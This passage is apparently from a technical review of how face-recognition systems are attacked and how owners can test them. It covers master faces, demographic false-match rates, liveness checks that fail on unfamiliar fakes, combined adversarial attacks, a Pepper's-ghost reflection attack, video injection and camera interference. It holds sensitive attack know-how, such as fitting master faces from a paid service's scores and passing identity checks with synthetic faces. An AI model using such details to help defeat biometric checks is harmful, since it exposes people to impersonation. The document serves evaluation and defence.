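With *r* = 0.4, this share is 12.5% on a circle and 7.5% on an ordinary sphere. It keeps falling as dimensions are added, because each one makes room for many more people on the whole sphere than within reach of a single point. In the formulas that Terhörst and colleagues fitted, capacity grows exponentially with *d*, while coverage grows only with the cube of *d*. By these formulas, the share is practically zero at the 128 or 512 dimensions of a real matcher. They could solve the problem exactly only for 3 to 10 dimensions, and recommend extrapolating beyond that only as a guide to the order of magnitude.

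The argument's assumption of perfect separation matters more than its extrapolation, because it rules out the crowded regions that a master face exploits. The argument also compares a master face with everyone the sphere could hold, although real people occupy a small and uneven part of it. It does show that the sphere has enough dimensions to make master faces useless if training could spread people out evenly. Friedlander and colleagues' results suggest that newer matchers have come closer to an even spread without reaching it.

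### Master faces fitted to a commercial service

The most recent work, *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (Paik, Kim and colleagues, 2026), makes the threat more realistic. The attacker knows which commercial face service a company uses, which is often public, and buys access to the same service. The service represents each face as a point on a sphere, and its scores for pairs of photos reveal how those points are arranged, except for a rotation of the whole sphere. Rotation doesn't change the distances between points, so the attacker can still work out where to place a few faces that together match the most people. Collecting the scores from Amazon's service cost about $100.

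The table gives the share of people matched at an FMR of 0.01%. The ranges cover two collections of target faces. The middle column is for attacks that used only a surrogate and no scores from the target.

| Target and number of tries | Random strangers | Master faces built on a surrogate | Master faces fitted to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElasticFace, 5 | 0.05% | 0.09–0.17% | 0.44% |
| ElasticFace, 30 | 0.33% | 1.2–1.6% | 1.7–2.2% |
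| Amazon, 5 | 0.05% | 0.04–0.19% | 0.14–0.16% |
| Amazon, 30 | 0.29–0.33% | 0.47–0.57% | 0.82–1.04% |

The results in the middle column partly revise the conclusion of Terhörst and colleagues. With a better search, master faces built on one matcher do transfer to another. With 30 tries, they did about four or five times as well as random faces on ElasticFace but less than twice as well on Amazon's service, where they had no consistent advantage with five tries.

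Paik and colleagues report improvements of up to 9.5 times over random faces, but that figure was measured at an FMR of 0.001%, where the result depends on only a few matches. A coverage of 0.04% in their larger collection means about four faces out of 10,572. The targets and the people used to plan the attack also all came from web photos, so an attacker with a poor idea of who was enrolled would probably do worse.

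These rates are low for an attack on a single account, but they matter more in a one-to-many search. The formula used for the watchlist also applies to an attacker with five tries at the boarding gate with 420 passengers. Random faces, with a 0.049% chance of matching a given passenger, would match somebody about 19% of the time. The master faces fitted to Amazon's service, with a 0.143% chance, would match somebody about 45% of the time. To keep the attacker's chance below 1%, the owner could enrol only seven people against these master faces, compared with about 20 against random faces.

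Neither figure accounts for the liveness check or the staff, because the experiment used digital images. Nguyen and colleagues did photograph two of their master faces, printed on paper and displayed on a laptop screen. In 19 of 24 cases, the photographs matched more people than ordinary strangers did. However, none of the matchers had a liveness check, and the thresholds were so loose that ordinary strangers matched about 10% of the time.

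### Whether training data or architecture matters more

FACESEC found that knowing the exact training set added very little to most attacks with wearables, but master faces seem to be different. Nguyen and colleagues built five master faces, each using one matcher and one collection of people, and counted a face as a success if it matched more people than ordinary strangers' faces did.

| Surrogate compared with the target | Tested on the collection used in the search | Tested on other collections |
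|---|---|---|
| The same model | 9 of 12 | 7 of 24 |
| Same training set, different architecture | 6 of 16 | 3 of 32 |
| Same architecture, different training set | 0 of 8 | 1 of 16 |
| Different training set and architecture | 2 of 24 | 1 of 48 |

Sharing a training set raised the overall success rate from 4% to 19%, while sharing only the architecture left it at 4%. This may be because the training data determines which kinds of people a matcher gives similar embeddings. A computed pattern on a pair of glasses can rely on quirks of the network's weights, but a master face depends on where real people's embeddings lie. Two networks with different architectures may learn similar arrangements of those embeddings from the same photos.

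The evidence is thin, though. The comparison used only five matchers, and one of those counted as sharing a training set was also trained on a second collection. Many of the tests overlap. One test collection had so few people that one or two matches could turn a failure into a success, and even a very small improvement could count as a success. Ordinary strangers matched between 0.3% and 14% of the time, far more often than a border gate would allow. The comparison is still worth repeating with current matchers and strict thresholds, because few other results show that knowing the training data clearly helps an impersonator.

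### Faces that share an attribute

The master faces fitted to Amazon's service looked like white men to human viewers, but they also matched women and people of other ethnic origins. *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (2023) shows nine synthetic faces that look identical but match different groups of people. Visual similarity is evidently a poor guide to how close two faces' embeddings are.

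In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) propose a geometric explanation. A recognition model represents faces as points on a *d*-dimensional sphere, and they suggest that the points for faces with a common attribute, such as being female, contain a sphere with only *k* dimensions. This lower-dimensional sphere passes surprisingly close to almost every point on the full one.

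To see why, choose the axes so that the smaller sphere lies in the first *k* dimensions, and take the embedding *u* of some man. The closest point on the smaller sphere lies in the direction of *u*'s shadow on those *k* dimensions, and the cosine similarity between that point and *u* equals the length of the shadow. Since *u* has length one, the squares of its *d* coordinates add up to one. If *u* points in a random direction, each square averages 1/*d*, and the *k* squares that make up the shadow add up to *k*/*d* on average. So

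$$\text{expected similarity} \approx \sqrt{\frac{k}{d}} = \sqrt{\frac{128}{512}} = 0.5$$

for a smaller sphere of 128 dimensions in an embedding of 512. Many matchers accept two faces as the same person when their embeddings are within about 70 degrees, which is a similarity of 0.34. The result also varies little: with these dimensions, most random directions give a similarity within 0.05 of 0.5. Nearly every man's embedding would therefore have a point on the female sphere close enough to match it.

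Rearranging the formula shows that an attacker needs *k* ≥ *d*τ² dimensions, where τ is the threshold. At a threshold of 0.34, that is about 60 of the 512. Raising the threshold to 0.5 would increase the number to 128, but the system would also reject more genuine users.

The calculation assumes that embeddings point in random directions, which real ones don't, and that every point on the smaller sphere corresponds to a face with the attribute, which nobody has proved. To test the second assumption, Kim and colleagues blended embeddings of faces that shared a sex or race and turned the blends back into images. The resulting faces kept the shared attribute, which supports the assumption for the attributes they tested.

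They then tested it on Amazon's service, after collecting some scores from the service that they could reuse for every target. For each target, the service compared a photo with 100 prepared images in a single batch, and the team used the resulting scores to produce a face of the opposite sex. At the default threshold, up to 93.87% of these faces had the intended sex and passed as the target. At the stricter threshold that Amazon recommends for police work, the highest rate was 13.70%, though it reached 41% in a separate comparison that used celebrity photos and also changed apparent race.

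The attack's success depended mostly on those scores. Faces made using only a surrogate model passed at most 48% of the time with photos from LFW, and almost never with photos from a more demographically balanced collection. An attacker who knows only that faces have this structure must still learn how the particular service arranges them.

This attack starts from one person's photo, whereas a master face is meant to match people the attacker knows nothing about. Someone can use the attack to make a picture that looks like a different person but matches their own face. Members of the team put such pictures on dating profiles and then passed the apps' identity checks with their own faces. A liveness check doesn't stop this, because the person in front of the camera is real and the synthetic face is in the profile.

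### What an average false match rate hides

An attacker doesn't need a synthetic face to exploit a badly chosen average FMR. Many tests pair a man with a woman, or a child with a pensioner, and a good matcher almost never confuses them. These easy pairs lower the FMR. Someone choosing a passport to borrow would look for a holder of the same sex and of similar age and origin, so the chance of a false match would be higher than the rate in the test report.

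Suppose a test population is split evenly into 50 groups by sex (two), age band (five) and region of origin (five). One random pair in 50 would come from the same group. If all the false matches came from those pairs, their FMR would be 50 times the average. A system rated at one in a million would then have a rate of one in 20,000 for impostors from the target's own group, who are the most likely to try. Real matchers also produce some false matches between groups, so the multiple would be somewhat lower for this population.

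Patrick Grother and two NIST co-workers tested 189 algorithms in 2019 and found that false match rates (FMRs) often varied between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. With good-quality application photos, FMRs were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. They were higher for women than for men, and higher for the very old and the very young than for middle-aged people. Pairing people of the same sex, age and origin raised the FMR well above the rate for random pairs.

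Several algorithms from Chinese developers were an exception, with low false match rates for East Asian faces. Training on more East Asian faces would explain this result, which is some of the better evidence that training data causes part of the difference. NIST couldn't test the explanation because it didn't have access to the training sets. An attacker who knows where a supplier is based might still reasonably guess which groups' faces its matcher confuses.

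Algorithms have improved a great deal since 2019, but the problem remains. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) reports a test of one system on video of 4,991 synthetic people. With the threshold set for an overall FMR of 0.1%, Indonesian and Afro-Caribbean faces had FMRs 2 to 2.5 times as high. If the same multiple held for the airport watchlist of 10,000 people, and everyone on it belonged to the traveller's group, the chance of a false alarm would rise from 9.5% to as much as 22%.

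The same study also covered likelihood ratios, which are used in court to express how many times more probable a score is if two images show the same person than if they show different people. On security camera stills, using one calibration for everyone overstated the evidence for Afro-Caribbean faces and understated it for European ones. The most overstated and most understated groups differed by a factor of about seven.

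The owner can lower every group's FMR by raising the threshold, but staff would then have more trouble spotting each impostor that the matcher still accepts. The remaining false matches are the pairs that the matcher scores as most similar, and they seem to look more alike to people too. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), as the algorithm's threshold became stricter, reviewers more often judged the two strangers in a false match to be the same person, and were less often certain that they were different.

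## Testing the liveness check on attacks missing from its training

An impersonator who wears a mask or holds up a photograph has to pass the liveness check as well as the matcher. Most modern liveness checks are neural networks trained on labelled examples of genuine faces and fakes. An attacker who knows which fakes the developer used can look for a kind the developer didn't use. The system's owner therefore needs to know how much worse the check performs on kinds of fake it wasn't trained on.

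### The cues and where they come from

*Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025) describes the main cues that liveness checks have used. Paper and screens have a different fine texture from skin. A photo of a photo tends to have distorted colours, glare or extra blur. Blood flow slightly changes the colour of living skin with each heartbeat, which a camera can detect and a printed photo can't reproduce. Some systems estimate depth, since a sheet of paper is flat, or ask the person to blink or turn their head.

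Each cue catches only some fakes, since a mask has depth and a recorded video can blink. Developers have therefore mostly stopped choosing cues by hand and let a network find its own in the examples. But the network may learn something accidental. Yusuf, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection* that a cue which separates genuine from fake within one collection may reflect the recording conditions as much as the attack itself. If most of the fakes were filmed in one room, for example, the network might learn to recognise the room.

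Much of the research uses the same four public collections: MSU-MFSD, CASIA-FASD, Replay-Attack and OULU-NPU. *Learning Unknown Spoof Prompts for Generalized Face Anti-Spoofing* (2025) notes that they contain only print and screen-replay attacks. If a supplier relied on these collections, an attacker could guess that its liveness check was not trained on masks or heavy makeup.

### Attacks accepted and genuine people rejected

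Like the matcher, a liveness check compares a score with a threshold. The standard names for its two error rates are the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER):

$$\text{APCER} = \frac{\text{attacks accepted as genuine}}{\text{all attacks of one type}}, \qquad \text{BPCER} = \frac{\text{genuine attempts rejected as attacks}}{\text{all genuine attempts}}$$

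Many papers report only the average of these two error rates, called ACER or HTER. An average of 5% could mean that the check accepts no attacks and rejects 10% of genuine people, or that it accepts 10% of attacks and rejects no genuine people. At a gate with 10,000 travellers a day, a check of the first kind would send 1,000 genuine travellers to the staff. *Diff-IrisPAD* (2026), which applies liveness detection to irises, notes that the international standard has deprecated the averaged rate, although researchers still use it for comparison with older results.

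It is more useful to fix the share of attacks that the owner will let through and report how many genuine people the check then rejects. *FD-MAD* (2026) recommends this because it shows how a given level of security affects genuine users. The APCER should also be reported separately for each type of attack, because attackers choose the type. A check that stops every photo but only half of all masks has a good average if the test contains mostly photos, but an attacker who knows this will use a mask and get through about half the time.

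### Leaving something out on purpose

An ordinary test splits one collection of images into training and test sets, so both sets contain the same cameras, rooms and kinds of fake. To measure how well a liveness check works on a new camera, room or kind of fake, a tester leaves it out of training and uses it only in the test. The difference between the two tests' error rates estimates how much worse the check performs on unfamiliar material.

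In *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, Lorenz, George and Marcel (2026) trained liveness checks on one of the four collections at a time and tested each check on all four. DeepPixBiS, a compact network designed for this task, had an average error of 3.4% on the collection it had trained on and 43.1% on the others, where guessing would give 50%. After training on Replay-Attack, it made no errors on that collection's test images, but its average error ranged from 47% to 61% on the other three.

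All four collections consist of prints and replays, so an unfamiliar kind of fake can't explain most of this failure, but the cameras, lighting, printers and screens were different. The threshold may also be partly responsible, since Lorenz and colleagues fixed it in advance, as an owner has to, and a threshold that suits one collection may not suit another. In either case, an attacker may not need a new kind of fake if the check is used in conditions unlike those in its training data.

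Large general-purpose image networks had the same problem. Lorenz and colleagues tested 24 of them, training only a final layer to separate genuine from fake. The most accurate had an average error of 1.6% on its own collection and 32.0% on the others.

More training data reduces the gap. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing* (2026) describes the usual test, which trains on three of the collections and tests on the fourth, and a harder version that trains on only two. In *DINOFAS*, Ibrahim, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) ran the three-collection test and several others on the same method, so its results can be compared when different things are missing from training.

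| What is new in the test | Attacks accepted | Genuine rejected | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surroundings, such as lighting | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| The prints and screens used for the attack | 2.1% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| The phone camera | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| All three | 5.0% | 0.8% | 2.9% |
| The whole collection | Not separated | Not separated | 9.1% (3.8–17.3%) |
| One of 14 types of attack | Not separated | Not separated | 4.3% (0–19.6%) |

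The first four rows come from OULU-NPU, whose makers recorded it with six phones. A new phone from the same project caused almost no errors, while a new collection caused an average error of 9.1%. A supplier who has only left out one of its own cameras may therefore have a much too favourable idea of how the check will do at a customer's site. (The networks behind these rows also had different training images, so not all of the difference comes from what was new.)

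The last row uses SiW-Mv2, a collection with an unusually wide range of fakes. *Primitive-Driven Compositional Forensic Visual Prompting for Open-World Face Anti-Spoofing* (2026) lists its 14 types of fake, including prints, replays, five kinds of mask or model head, three kinds of makeup, and items that cover only the eyes or mouth. Ibrahim and colleagues trained on 13 types and tested on the remaining one, repeating this for each type. They also list earlier methods' results. The table gives the average error for some of the types.

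| Type left out of training | MD-FAS | DINO | DINOFAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty glasses | 29.5% | 8.5% | 19.6% |
| Makeup to impersonate someone | 24.5% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Makeup to hide one's identity | 1.3% | 18.2% | 7.5% |
| Cosmetic makeup | 10.9% | 18.9% | 6.3% |
| Printed photo | 9.6% | 14.0% | 9.9% |
| Silicone mask | 9.2% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Paper mask | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The weak points differ between methods. Makeup intended to hide a person's identity was among the easiest attacks for MD-FAS to detect and one of the hardest for DINO. An attacker who knows which fakes were missing from training therefore still has to find out which of them work on the target check, by querying it or building a surrogate.

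A simple fake can be harder to detect than an elaborate one. Two of the three methods made far fewer errors on silicone masks than on printed photos, possibly because the training data still included other masks when silicone masks were left out. When paper masks are left out, even more similar types remain. To test how the check handles masks it has never seen, a tester should leave out every kind of mask at once.

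The stricter test in *Primitive-Driven Compositional Forensic Visual Prompting* trains on one of the four simple collections and tests on SiW-Mv2 or another varied collection. The camera, the surroundings and most of the attack types are then all new, which is probably closer to what a determined attacker would arrange. An owner can build a similar test from three comparisons:

| Keep in training | Leave out | What the comparison measures |
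|---|---|---|
| All types of attack | One site or camera | Whether the check has learned the recording conditions |
| All sites and cameras | One whole family of attacks | Whether the check can detect a new kind of fake |
| Some of each | A site and a family together | How the check does when both change |

For each comparison, the tester should train a second check on data that includes the missing part, keep the number of training images the same, and use the same test images for both checks. Otherwise, the tester could mistake the effect of a smaller training set or a harder test for the effect of novelty. The tester should set the threshold before looking at the new attacks.

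### A mask that none of the checks had seen

Manasa and colleagues recorded people wearing stretchable masks printed with somebody else's face, and ran five published liveness checks on the videos. The checks had trained on public collections that contained no masks of this kind. The team used four ready-made versions of each check, each trained with a different collection left out, and set the threshold so that 5% of the masks passed. The table shows how many genuine people each check then rejected, with the standard deviation across the four versions.

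| Liveness check | Genuine rejected, mask worn on the face | Genuine rejected, mask worn on the back of the head |
|---|---|---|
| CF | 1.9% ± 0.5 | 7.8% ± 3.7 |
| DGUA | 3.4% ± 2.8 | 3.4% ± 1.7 |
| FLIP | 10.4% ± 3.1 | 6.7% ± 3.2 |
| LMFD | 16.5% ± 3.0 | 12.9% ± 2.9 |
| GACD | 32.6% ± 37.8 | 35.7% ± 36.7 |

The best check handled the new mask well, while the worst would have rejected about a third of genuine users on average. GACD's wide spread also shows how much results can depend on the choice of training collections, even when none of them contains the fake being tested.

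These figures probably overstate how well all five checks would work in practice. An owner would need examples of the new masks to find the threshold that accepts exactly 5% of them, and would have none when the first mask arrived. With a threshold chosen beforehand, the share of masks accepted could be far from 5%. The genuine videos also came from only 100 people, all filmed without glasses in the same office with the same model of phone, so a gate could reject genuine travellers more often. The results cover only the liveness check, so they don't show how often the matcher would have accepted the masks.

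### Training on more varied data

The most direct remedy is to train on several collections, so that cues tied to one camera or room stop being useful. Yusuf and colleagues found that one method's average error on an unfamiliar collection fell from 11.4% after training on one collection to 3.7% after training on three. Adding a fourth, the large CelebA-Spoof collection, reduced the error to 2.4%.

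The training method also affects the error rate. Yusuf and colleagues start from CLIP, a general-purpose image network, and adjust a small number of additional weights. During training they hide 30% of each image and make the network predict what a second copy, which is given the whole face, computes for the hidden parts. This is meant to make the network represent local detail across the face instead of relying on a single clue. Ordinary training of the same network on the same four collections gave an average error of 3.5%, and the extra task reduced that by about a third.

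Ibrahim and colleagues deal with differences between cameras more explicitly. Their network separates features that seem to describe an image's style, such as its lighting and compression, from the rest, and mixes the style of one image with that of another. A genuine face keeps the label "genuine" in its new style, so the network learns to rely less on style. It only mixes styles between two genuine faces or two fakes. When the team removed this restriction, the average error rose from 9.1% to 13.4%, perhaps because part of what the method treats as style is evidence that an image is fake.

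It is hard to tell from averages how many genuine users a check would reject. If Yusuf and colleagues' two error rates were equal, a check trained on three collections would reject about 37 of every thousand genuine users and accept about 37 of every thousand attacks. For a check trained on four, both figures would be about 24. Accepting fewer attacks would mean rejecting more genuine users. The mask test is more direct evidence, since all five of its checks were trained on several collections. To stop 95% of the masks worn on the face, they rejected between 2% and 33% of genuine users.

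### Learning what genuine faces look like

Attackers can keep inventing new fakes, but genuine faces change much less. Some developers therefore train a check only on genuine faces, so that it rejects anything that looks different. The training data then contains no fakes, so in principle an attacker could not use it to learn which fakes the check was trained to catch.

DINOFAS is a partial version of this idea. It learns a single centre *c* for genuine faces and measures how far the features *z* of a new image lie from it:

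$$d = \left\| \frac{z}{\|z\|} - \frac{c}{\|c\|} \right\|$$

As in a face matcher, only the directions matter. Training pulls genuine faces to within a distance of 0.5 from the centre, or about 29 degrees, and pushes fakes beyond 1.6, or about 106 degrees. In use, the check rejects any face too far from the centre, whatever the reason.

DINOFAS still needs fakes to learn what to push away, and a second part of it learns to name the type of fake. Training with the distance alone gave an average error of 14.2% on unfamiliar collections, compared with 9.1% for the full method, so information about known fakes helped with conditions the network had not seen.

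Stricter methods, such as *Learning Unknown Spoof Prompts* and *SLIP* (2025), train only on images of real faces. *SLIP* reports that earlier methods of this kind performed poorly. It does much better than they did, and about as well as leading methods that train on fakes, but it relies on written descriptions of possible attacks, such as a photo or a print. It therefore still depends on a list of known fakes, and an attacker could look for one that the list doesn't include.

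Among genuine users, this approach is most likely to reject those whose faces the network places far from the centre. A scarf, a skin condition or a new model of camera can have this effect. In the OULU-NPU tests, DINOFAS rejected at most 1.7% of genuine attempts. When the surroundings, camera and attack materials were all new, it rejected 0.8% of genuine attempts but accepted 5.0% of attacks. LMFD, an older method, rejected 3.3% of genuine attempts and accepted 2.5% of attacks in the same test. DINOFAS may have had a more lenient threshold there, so a fair comparison would hold one of the two rates fixed.

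### Adjusting the check to the place where it works

If a check fails because the site is unlike its training data, the owner can give it some examples from the site. *Optimal Transport-Guided Source-Free Adaptation for Face Anti-Spoofing* (Li, Zhao and colleagues) describes a way to do this with ten genuine images and ten fakes. The network represents each class, genuine or fake, by 50 typical points learned in training. The method moves these points towards where the site's genuine and fake images lie, while trying to preserve the points' arrangement. The owner can do this without sending any faces to the supplier or receiving the supplier's model.

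Before the adjustment, the average error on an unfamiliar collection was 3.4%. Moving the points reduced it to 3.2%, and training a small additional classifier reduced it to 2.9%. The improvement was modest, partly because the original network was already strong.

It is also small compared with another effect that Li and colleagues measured. Researchers often test a network repeatedly during training and report its best result, but an owner cannot know which version will do best at a new site. When Li and colleagues averaged the last ten tests instead, the error rate of their unadjusted network rose from 3.4% to 5.3%, and that of an earlier method, SA-FAS, rose from 7.8% to 14.1%. Many published error rates on unfamiliar collections may be too low for the same reason.

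Ten fakes are harder to obtain than ten genuine images, because somebody has to make them. Adjusting with genuine images alone lowered the error slightly on two of the four collections, left it unchanged on one, and raised it from 5.3% to 6.4% on Replay-Attack. The average error was 3.6%, slightly worse than with no adjustment. Li and colleagues suggest that Replay-Attack is so different from the other collections that the method needs examples of both classes. This is a problem for owners, who would most want an adjustment to work at an unusual site.

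Li and colleagues also held one error rate at 1% and measured the other, which fell from an average of 9.8% to 6.8% with the small classifier. They don't state which rate they held fixed. If it was the share of attacks accepted, the adjustment reduced the number of genuine users rejected from 98 to 68 per thousand. If it was the share of genuine users rejected, the adjustment reduced the number of attacks accepted by the same amount. Either way, the measured rate was still more than twice the headline average of about 3%.

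The owner should choose the examples deliberately rather than collect them from everyday traffic, because an attacker who could get fakes into the "genuine" set might gradually teach the check to accept them, much as Lovisotto and colleagues' attacker shifted a stored template.

### Fooling the matcher and the liveness check together

Attacks computed to fool a matcher usually fail against a liveness check. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models*, tested eight existing methods that alter an image's pixels so that a matcher accepts it as someone else. When the methods were applied to photographs of fakes from OULU-NPU, at most 2.9% of any method's images got past both a matcher and a liveness check that the attacker had not used to design them.

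Zhou and colleagues then computed the changes on two surrogates at once, one for each component. The simplest version adds the two goals together, so that each change has to make the face more like the victim's and also raise the "live" score. This increased joint success from 1.4% to 9.2% in one set of tests. Three additions raised it further:

| Added to the attack | Joint success against an unseen liveness check |
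|---|---|
| Matcher only | 1.4% |
| Plus a higher "live" score on the surrogate | 9.2% |
| Plus moving the image's features away from those typical of fakes | 20.6% |
| Plus matching the overall style of a live photo | 22.6% |
| Plus reducing conflict between the two goals | 37.2% |

The largest gains came from the third row and the last. Moving an image away from the general distribution of fakes is more likely to work on other networks than raising the surrogate's score, which can exploit quirks of that one network. The last addition helps because it searches for pixel changes that both improve the match and make the image look more live. A change that improves the match may otherwise make the image look less live.

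With other surrogate matchers, joint success ranged from 12% (against matchers trained to resist such attacks) to 37% on OULU-NPU and reached 61% on CASIA. But these rates seem to include the surrogate matcher itself. Against the surrogate liveness check, for instance, joint success was 56%, although no unseen matcher accepted more than 45% of the same images. An attacker who has neither model would succeed roughly 12–26% of the time on OULU-NPU and about 50% on CASIA, if we multiply the average success on unseen matchers by the success on the unseen liveness check where Zhou and colleagues report both.

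The tests used stored images, with no printed or worn patterns, so the attack would need access to the image after it left the camera. An attacker with that access could start from an ordinary selfie instead of a photographed fake, which would make the liveness check easier to pass. The results still show that an owner can't assume the liveness check will reject an image that fools the matcher.

### The Ghost Attack

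*Ghost Attack* (Fitzsimmons and Czajka, October 2026) describes a physical attack on several components of a recognition system. It adapts Pepper's ghost, a nineteenth-century stage illusion in which a sheet of glass reflects a hidden figure so that it seems to stand among the actors. In the attack, glass between the camera and the attacker reflects a picture of another person's face, so the camera records a mixture of the two faces. The attacker doesn't need to compute anything or know which models the system uses. Few training collections contain a transparent reflection.

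The researchers report that the attack defeats the matcher, the liveness check and the detector for morphs (images blended from two faces). But they used photographs on a laptop screen instead of living people, both for the attacker's face and for the "genuine" faces without a reflection. The table shows the share of video frames that each liveness check accepted as live.

| Liveness check | Photo on a screen, no reflection | With a strong reflection |
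|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 94% | 96% |
| DeepPixBiS | 90% | 80% |
| DeepFace | 95% | 88% |

All three checks accepted a photo on a screen as a live person even before the reflection was added. The reflection moved two of them closer to rejecting it. The initial failure looks much like the one Lorenz and colleagues found, in which a familiar kind of attack succeeds under unfamiliar conditions. It is still unknown how the checks would respond to a living person behind the glass.

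Impersonation was also less successful than it appears from the headline figures. At a false match rate (FMR) of 5%, ArcFace matched the attacker to somebody else in 33% of frames, but in most of those frames that person was not the reflected target. At an FMR of 1%, which is ten times Frontex's limit, five matchers identified the reflected target in 0–7% of frames. Several tries help the attacker, though. In 27 of 100 videos, the most vulnerable matcher accepted the attacker as the target in at least one frame.

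The reflection was better at hiding the attacker. At the same FMR, the matchers recognised the original face in only 26–57% of frames, including some with a weak reflection. Morph detectors missed 16–61% of the frames when set to flag 3% of genuine images. Fitzsimmons and Czajka tested the three components separately, so their results don't show how often the same frame would pass all of them. Staff at an airport gate would probably notice a sheet of glass in front of a traveller, but no one is watching at an unattended kiosk or when someone uses a phone.

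### Why injection avoids these checks

Presentation attacks leave evidence because the camera has to photograph an object. Paper has a texture, a screen has a pixel grid and reflections, and a mask has edges. An injection attack replaces the camera's video with another video before the system analyses it. If that video was made from a recording of a real face, it contains no paper, screen or mask to detect. The liveness check may work as designed and correctly classify the video as showing a living person, even though that person isn't in front of the camera.

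*Virtual camera detection* (2025) adds that attackers often combine injection with deepfake software that puts the victim's face on a moving person. If the software runs fast enough, the attacker can blink or turn when prompted. The software may leave traces in the video that a developer could train a detector to find, but that detector would have the same weakness to examples missing from its training.

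*X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) compared these routes on age checks that European adult websites use. It tested showing a screen to the phone's camera and two ways of replacing the camera's video in software. Showing a screen succeeded in 5 of 10 tests and was the least successful of the three, which the paper attributes to the widespread use of checks that look for screens. Ten tests are too few for a precise rate, but the order fits this explanation.

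A low APCER is therefore no evidence that a system can stop injection, and a tester has to measure injection separately. The defence has to establish where the video came from. *Virtual camera detection* describes a system that looks for signs that software has replaced the physical camera, without analysing the content of the picture. The paper treats this system as an addition to the liveness check. The risk of injection depends on who controls the device. A customer opening a bank account at home owns the phone and can alter its software, while a traveller at a border gate would have to gain access to the agency's equipment.

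### Interference with the camera

An attacker can also disturb the camera itself. In *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) produced coloured vertical lines in an unmodified phone's video by holding a transmitter close to the phone. This attack uses neither a fake object nor injected video, so it falls outside the defences against both. The usual training data, collections of genuine faces and fakes, also contains few images with this kind of damage.

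At an FMR of 0.1%, a commercial matcher rejected 22% of genuine comparisons, up from 0%. DINOv3, a general-purpose image network not trained specifically to tell faces apart, rejected 100%, up from under 1%. Two large matchers trained with the ArcFace loss still made no errors. Three older or smaller matchers rejected about 8% instead of 5–6%, a difference well within the variation between samples.

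The test used photos of 50 people on a screen and compared frames from the same short video. A gate compares the live image with a clean passport photo, so interference that affects only one of the two images might do more harm there. The researchers did not test a liveness check, which might reject the striped image as abnormal and send the traveller to staff, or accept it because the face behind the stripes is real. An owner can find out by adding damaged images of genuine people to the liveness test and recording both error rates for them separately.

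## Testing systems that score people as threats

Some systems score how dangerous a traveller seems instead of checking who the traveller is. The score may come from a face, behaviour or records such as ticket purchases, and travellers with low scores avoid closer inspection. A tester has to find out whether the input has any relation to danger before asking how an attacker could get a low score.

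### Whether a face carries the signal

Wu and Zhang (2016), in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, defend a classifier they trained to distinguish criminals from other men by their faces alone. They used identity photos of 1,856 Chinese men aged 18 to 55 and labelled 730 of them as criminals. The best of their four models, a neural network, correctly labelled 89.5% of photos it had not trained on. Always answering "non-criminal" would have been right 61% of the time. On average, the men labelled criminal had a more curved upper lip, eyes slightly closer together, and a narrower angle between lines from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth.

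Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Todorov, in *Physiognomy's New Clothes*, object that these measurements may only reflect whether someone is smiling. Smiling pulls the corners of the mouth apart, which widens that angle and flattens the upper lip. They also noticed that the non-criminals in the published examples wore white collars. If the classifier relied on either cue, anyone who knew the photo collection could easily lower their score by relaxing their face or changing their shirt.

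Wu and Zhang reply that the collars weren't in the images given to the classifier, because they had cropped every photo to the face, though they described the crop in their original paper as including the upper neck. They had controlled for obvious expressions such as smiling, but not for fainter ones. Their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smile on the non-criminal faces and found them only somewhat more relaxed. This is a significant concession, because most people can relax their face for a photo. They also admit that they couldn't control for social class, and expect the classifier would have done worse if they had.

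The researchers shuffled the labels at random and retrained the network to show that it had not merely memorised its training photos. Accuracy fell to 48%. This is good evidence that the two sets of photos differ, but the difference may not be in the men themselves. All the criminals' photos were government-issued portraits, while most of the others came from the websites of organisations such as law firms and estate agents, which presumably want their staff to look approachable.

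Wu and Zhang tried to remove traces of the different cameras by adding visible noise to the photos. The neural network's accuracy dropped to 77%, while models that used only the positions of facial landmarks, such as the corners of the mouth, lost two to six percentage points. The cameras therefore can't explain the whole result, but differences in expression could, because smiling moves those landmarks.

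A model can separate photos of criminals from other photos very accurately just because the two sets come from different sources. In *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020) labelled 1,721 police mugshots "criminal" and 1,721 photos from the web collection LFW "non-criminal", then trained a simple model on 60% of them. It labelled the rest correctly 95.9% of the time. They then gave it 689 photos from a third collection, in which they expected hardly anyone to have a conviction, and it labelled 63% of them "criminal".

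People also mistake features of a photograph for features of the face. Scientific American's *Can We Read a Person's Character from Facial Images?* describes a study in which participants guessed from dating-site photos whether people were rich or poor. They were right about 57% of the time, but only 51.5% of the time with photos taken under standard conditions, so most of their above-chance accuracy came from the photographs rather than the faces.

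Bowyer and colleagues propose a rule for such research that nobody should publish a result if the photos for each label come from a different source. A more convincing test would use pairs of identical twins in which only one twin has a criminal record, or pairs of similar-looking people cropped from the same group photo. They mention one Cornell study that took all its photos from one source. Its human judges did slightly better than chance, and its researchers attributed much of this to context outside the face.

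### What the labels and error rates mean

Even a perfect set of photos would need labels, and Bowyer and colleagues doubt that anyone can define those labels. A developer might have five photos of one man, taken before he thinks of a crime, while he plans it, after he commits it, in prison, and after his release. The developer has to decide which of them show a criminal face, and every answer implies something odd, such as that a conviction changes a man's features. Laws also vary, so a marijuana user may be a criminal in one US state but not in the next.

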